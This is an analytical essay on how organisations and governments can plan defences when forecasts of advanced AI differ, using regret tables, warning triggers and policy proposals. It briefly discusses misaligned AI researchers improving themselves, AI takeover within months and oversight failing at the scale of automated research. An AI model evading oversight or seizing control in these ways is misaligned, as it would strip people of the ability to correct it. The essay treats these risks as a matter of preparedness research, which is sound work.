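Few organisations can start every slow project at once, because the projects compete for the same engineers and money. It is hard to choose between them by working backwards from the date the danger will arrive, because forecasts published in 2026 ranged from early 2027 to the middle of the century, and they weren't all for the same milestone.

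### What each forecast dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will exist. A company has one when it would rather do research with AI alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect this in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

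Chan and colleagues are more cautious in their September 2026 paper, whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as AI making advances in months or less that would otherwise take years, and they don't say when one will begin. But they write that tentative extrapolations suggest AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects, a step towards such an explosion, by mid-2028.

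That date assumes that METR's time horizon keeps doubling about every three months, as it has since 2024, rather than every seven months, as it did before. Five doublings would turn a time horizon of 16 hours into 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work. This would take about 15 months at the newer rate and almost three years at the older one.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). Its spring 2026 survey, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

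| Forecast | What it dates | When | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | No large deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No large deliberate slowdown |
| Chan and colleagues | AI that completes months-long research projects | Mid-2028, tentatively | Time horizons keep doubling every three months |
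| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than strong professionals in every non-physical job | Median of 2050 | It arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median of 2047 | It arrives before 2100 |

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. A laboratory could replace its researchers with AI years before AI outperforms good lawyers and accountants. But the panel was forecasting something close to AI that can automate all white-collar work, and forecasts for that still disagree. The panel answered before METR's study of Anthropic came out, which explains some of the gap, but probably not two decades of it.

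A hospital or a power company needs to know when an attacker will first be able to do a particular kind of damage, which none of these dates shows. GPT-6.2 Astra could take over AISI's hardest simulated network in November 2026, before any of the milestones in the table.

### How far a forecast moved in three months

The AI Futures Project regularly publishes its forecasts and explains its changes, so readers can see how a careful forecast changes over time. Its researchers moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, according to the LessWrong post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that in April Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

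Part of that change came from new measurements, and part came from Kokotajlo lowering his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A forecast can therefore move by a year without any change in the trend it extrapolates.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had hardly changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later METR published its study, and the group calculated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. (This is slightly below the 1.8 obtained by adding up METR's figures, and is consistent with taking 80 per cent of a doubling in logarithmic terms, since $2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$.) Even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance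 of a speedup that large by November.

Kokotajlo's August forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. A defender who trusted that date and needed 18 months to prepare would have planned to start in mid-2027. According to the November forecast, a superhuman AI researcher could already exist by then.

The November forecast is also too uncertain to base preparations on. METR's study influenced it most, and that study's range for the speedup was wide. Lifland and colleagues' own methods give median dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. They also say that they published quickly, that their modelling may contain errors, and that they haven't worked out why their earlier model was wrong.

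One could try to correct forecasts for past errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly all had underestimated progress. Most forecasters expected METR's 80 per cent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate progress, and only slightly.

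But this doesn't justify moving every date forward. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. They misjudged what models can do, but a defender also cares about how soon people use those abilities.

Some evidence suggests slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work, where tasks are messier than on benchmarks. He finds that the length of real research task that AI completes reliably at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published anything as detailed, so his finding doesn't directly contradict METR's. But it suggests that a speedup at one company may be a poor guide to the others.

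Zvi Mowshowitz rightly argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes that everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not.

### Three ways to plan

**Preparing for the most likely case.** A planner picks the speed of progress that seems most probable, estimates when attackers would get the capability at that speed, subtracts the time needed to build the defence, and starts on the resulting date. This is easy to explain to whoever controls the budget, but the most likely speed can still have a less than even chance of being right. If a planner gives three speeds chances of 40, 35 and 25 per cent, a plan based on the first has a 60 per cent chance of assuming the wrong speed.

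**Acting on a trigger.** A planner chooses an observable capability as the trigger, such as an AI model breaking into a well-protected test network. The organisation decides in advance what it will do when a model reaches the trigger, who will give the order and where the money will come from. Until then, it monitors the tests and spends almost nothing. This method doesn't require a forecast of how fast AI will progress, but the trigger must come early enough for the organisation to finish its preparations before they are needed.

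A planner can use a rule called minimax regret to choose an option that does tolerably well at every speed of progress considered. The planner lists several speeds, without having to agree with anyone on how likely each one is, and estimates the loss from each option at each speed, counting both what the option costs and the damage it fails to prevent. An option's regret at a given speed is its loss minus the loss of the best option at that speed. The planner picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

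### A worked example with invented costs

Consider an example, with invented numbers, in which a group of hospitals is planning for the next five years. Once attackers have a certain AI capability, their attacks will cost the hospitals $20 million a year if the hospitals are unprotected. Attackers get the capability after one year if progress is fast, after three years if it is moderate, and not within the five years if it is slow.

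The hospitals have four options. They can change nothing. They can rehearse restoring their systems and improve their backups, which costs $4 million, is ready almost at once and prevents a quarter of the damage. They can start separating their networks now, which costs $15 million and prevents 90 per cent of the damage. Or they can spend $1 million on watching for a trigger that fires six months before attackers get the capability, and separate their networks only then.

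Suppose first that separation takes effect immediately. The table gives total costs in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

| Option | Slow | Middle | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 (0) | 40 (21) | 80 (57) | 57 |
| Rehearse and back up | 4 (4) | 34 (15) | 64 (41) | 41 |
| Separate networks now | 15 (15) | 19 (0) | 23 (0) | 15 |
| Separate networks at the trigger | 1 (1) | 20 (1) | 24 (1) | 1 |

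The trigger does much better than the alternatives. It never costs more than $1 million above the best option, because the hospitals pay for separation only if they need it and always get it in time.

### When the defence takes two years to build

If separating the networks takes two years, the results are very different:

| Option | Slow | Middle | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 (0) | 40 (21) | 80 (39) | 39 |
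| Rehearse and back up | 4 (4) | 34 (15) | 64 (23) | 23 |
| Separate networks now | 15 (15) | 19 (0) | 41 (0) | 15 |
| Separate networks at the trigger | 1 (1) | 47 (28) | 51 (10) | 28 |

Starting now is the best choice by this rule, even though with fast progress the hospitals are still exposed for a year. Waiting for the trigger has gone from a largest regret of 1 to one of 28. At the middle speed it is even worse than changing nothing, because the hospitals pay for the separation but get only six months' use out of it before the five years end. (Counting a longer period would make it look somewhat better.)

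An organisation is exposed for the time its response takes minus the warning it gets, which here is 24 months minus six, or 18 months. A trigger that gives less warning than the response needs can't prevent the first attacks, however accurate it is, and can only limit how long the attacks go on.

Planning for the most likely case also does badly, even when the forecaster has the odds right. Suppose the chances are 50 per cent for slow progress, 30 for the middle speed and 20 for fast. Changing nothing is the cheapest option if progress is slow, but its expected cost across all three speeds is $28 million, compared with $21.4 million for separating the networks now.

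The hospitals can make the trigger work by doing the slow part in advance. Suppose a survey of which machines need to exchange data takes 18 of the 24 months and costs $3 million of the $15 million. If the hospitals do the survey now and leave the rest until the trigger fires, the remaining work takes six months, the same as the warning. The total costs are then 4, 20 and 42, and the largest regret is 4. However, the hospitals have to keep the survey up to date, or the remaining work will take longer than six months.

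Chan and colleagues recommend the same approach for governments. They want officials to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because progress in an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

Minimax regret also has a weakness, because it ignores how likely each scenario is. A planner can change the result by adding an absurdly fast scenario to the table, so the choice of scenarios matters about as much as the numbers.

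### Warnings that are hard to see

The trigger in the example always fires six months ahead, but a real one may not. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) points out that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen as one recognisable event and will take place almost entirely out of public view. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise expects self-improvement to come from many small gains in models, tools and the systems that connect agents, rather than from a single breakthrough.

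Outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" company releases for evidence on automated AI research, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown. CSET adds that recent transparency laws don't focus on the relevant indicators. Even METR's judgement that Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold took 16 weeks to become public, which would have used up most of a five-month lead.

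Tests that outsiders run make better triggers for preparing against cyberattacks, because nobody has to wait for a company to report results. But they can still leave defenders very little time. OpenAI's models went from never solving AISI's Zero Energy network to always solving it in only about four months. A defender who had chosen that test as an early warning would have had to act almost as soon as the first model made real progress on it.

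A trigger gives no warning at all of a model that misbehaves inside its developer's own systems, unless somebody tests earlier versions during training.

### Measures meant to work at any speed

Several groups have looked for policies that don't depend on a forecast. In their October paper for RAND, Sarma and colleagues propose options that they say perform well across a range of plausible trajectories. Two of the problems they identify, research agents' insider access and the lack of systematic reporting on automated research, exist however fast AI progresses, so securing the agents and collecting the missing figures would be worth doing even if progress stalled.

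A separate RAND paper applies similar thinking to American strategy. According to Clark in *Import AI 473*, it recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy, in which the United States spends money now to keep its options open because nobody yet knows which option is best.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made 23 recommendations in August in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*. It asks Congress to give CAISI, the American testing body, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. CAISI would write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and help lead a consortium on verification technology, the tools for checking whether someone is keeping an AI agreement.

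Severin Field, who led the interviews with 25 AI researchers, calls that list "low-regret". His own proposals are narrower. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, makes three:

- Congress should question AI companies' chief executives and senior researchers under oath about automated AI research.
- CAISI should run its own time-horizon benchmark, publish regular forecasts and interview company researchers anonymously.
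- The government should fund research on verifying AI treaties.

His reasoning starts from what he calls "adaptation lag", the widening gap between how fast AI advances and how fast institutions can respond. He found concern about this gap in 17 of the 25 interviews. The interviewees disagreed about red lines, but by his account all of them wanted the government to see more of what companies are doing and to get better at forecasting and building safeguards.

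Hearings take little time and money, so officials would have little reason to regret them however fast progress turns out to be. The benchmark is more doubtful. METR already struggles to measure the best models because tasks that take a person several days are hard to build, and a government agency would have the same difficulty. Officials might learn more from the anonymous interviews, since researchers see internal models months before the public does.

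Verification fits the worked example best of the proposals. The tools don't yet exist at scale and would take years to develop, so a government that waited until it wanted a treaty would have no way to enforce one. If nobody ever signs a treaty, the government loses only the cost of the research.

The Institute for Security and Technology's initiative plans to work with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies on thresholds, how to monitor AI systems that can modify themselves, and rules for escalating a warning. This work would make triggers work better, but defenders would still need to do the slow part of their response in advance.

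Chan and colleagues combine both approaches under three priorities: getting information about automated research, developing ways to steer and constrain it, and preparing society to adapt. Along with reporting rules, they suggest emergency plans for several extreme scenarios, war games, and agreed procedures for pausing particular research jobs in data centres. A pause procedure is useful mainly because it speeds up the response. Without one, officials could easily lose weeks finding out whom to call and what the law allows.

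### Whether resilience is enough

People who accept that the speed of progress is uncertain still disagree about what to do first. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that society should focus on resilience, its ability to absorb and recover from harm of any kind.

The best argument for building resilience rather than restricting AI is that a capability changes little until people put it to use, which tends to be slow. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals and power grids adopt technology even more slowly, since mistakes there can kill people. If AI spreads at that pace, society will meet most dangers while they are small and can learn from them. Resilience also works against threats nobody has predicted, whereas restricting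 AI to a few companies concentrates power and leaves everyone else unprepared if the restrictions fail. AI has had no large economic effects so far, even though it has progressed on benchmarks much faster than forecasters expected, and this supports the case for resilience.

Attackers don't have to wait for institutions to adopt anything, and neither do laboratories, as the rapid growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research shows. But slow adoption does delay defences. Chan and colleagues compare viruses, which spread by themselves, with vaccines, which people have to manufacture, distribute and give to each person separately. AI could speed up the design of both and still leave the defender further behind.

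Narayanan and Kapoor's case for relying on resilience would be weaker if attackers with a new capability caused widespread, lasting damage within weeks to organisations that had kept good backups and installed updates promptly. It gets stronger if such organisations keep recovering quickly as models improve.

### Whether preparation can wait for better AI

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), think it is reasonable to leave many hard problems, but not all of them, to future AI instead of preparing for them now. The reason to wait is that AI may soon be far better than people at research and planning.

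Waiting works only if helpful AI arrives before the problem does and people can still act on its advice. If a small group uses advanced AI to take control of a country, a later model that could have designed better safeguards won't help. Laws, treaties and institutions also need the consent of many people, and AI may not make getting it much faster. Chan and colleagues also warn that some safeguards, such as new laws and institutions, take years to put in place, so a government that waited for the capabilities to appear would start too late.

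A fair objection to early preparation is that it often aims at the wrong thing. People who write rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet have to guess how it will work, and a better AI system might later do the same job in a week for a fraction of the cost. These are strong reasons to postpone detailed technical problems, but weak reasons to postpone work that may not be possible later, such as agreeing on who can order a pause or making sure that no single official controls a government's AI systems.

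The case for starting early would weaken if AI began to speed up the steps that now depend on people. One sign would be open-source maintainers clearing their backlog of reported flaws without extra staff. That backlog is now growing, even though AI can already write many of the patches.

### Whether anything but prevention would work

Others think both positions miss the main danger. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. After METR's study, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

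Their strongest argument is that every defence has a limit, and a runaway process would pass it. Backups and separated networks might hold against an attacker twice as capable as today's, but not against one that keeps improving. Defenders would also depend on AI for much of their work, and that AI would come from the same process. Lifland and colleagues say that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that letting a misaligned one improve itself would leave people in an extremely bad position.

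The scale of automated research would make oversight hard even without bad intentions. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (small pieces of text) a day. A model produces around $5 \times 10^5$ tokens on a task of up to eight hours, so if such models reached expert level at today's running costs, those chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers. They say this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, but even two million would be far more than the company's few thousand staff could supervise.

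The regret table can't settle this dispute. A fourth column could represent runaway progress, in which every defence fails and the loss is $1,000 million whatever the hospitals do. Their options would then differ only in what they spent, so changing nothing would look best in that column. But if the table also included a pause that costs $50 million at every speed and prevents all the damage, every other option would have a regret of at least $950 million in the runaway column. The pause would then be the best choice by this measure even if the chance of runaway progress were one in a million. The answer depends on whether the table includes that column, so people have to argue about how likely runaway progress is and whether a pause would prevent it.

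The evidence that self-improvement will run away is weak, since estimates of the feedback vary widely and Cunningham and colleagues found that it wasn't yet strong enough to sustain itself. A pause that only careful developers observe could put the less careful ones ahead, and the tools for checking that everyone has stopped are still at an early stage. The power to stop research could also be abused, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favours.

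Supporters of prevention can answer that this is a reason to build the tools quickly. Field describes an open statement in which 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it.

Evidence against the prevention view would have to come from several generations of models for which AI did most of the research. If progress stayed steady and reviewers kept finding deliberately planted faults as often as before, a runaway loss of control would look much less likely. But a laboratory would have to risk losing control to get this evidence.

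### Present harms and the danger of a race

Field argues that if progress slows down, preparing "will have cost us very little". Critics of work on extreme risks would dispute this. Criminals already use AI for fraud and break-ins, and a security engineer who spends a year preparing for an unlikely catastrophe can't spend that year protecting people from those crimes. The money may be small by a government's standards, but skilled people are scarce enough that the Log4Shell emergency pulled staff away from other security work.

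This objection is weaker for defences that also help today. In the worked example, separating the networks had a regret of 15 with slow progress because it prevented nothing. If the finished separation also saved the hospitals $2 million a year in losses to ordinary criminals, the regret would fall to 9. Backups and faster updates are even easier to justify this way. War games and treaty verification don't have such benefits, so their supporters have to argue that the extreme cases are likely enough, or bad enough, to justify the expense.

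Preparation can also make rivals go faster. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 468*, one of the seven categories in the IFP list is extending the American lead in AI so that the country has more time to manage the risks. A lead provides that time only if the country is willing to slow down. Until it does, the policy looks the same from abroad as an attempt to win. Chan and colleagues note that a state might use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who expect this could threaten or take preemptive action.

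The danger is much smaller for most of the other measures. Better backups in American hospitals, or a reliable way for inspectors to check data centres in both countries, would give China little reason to speed up its AI development. It would have an obvious reason to do so if the United States announced that it was preparing for superintelligence by trying to build it first.
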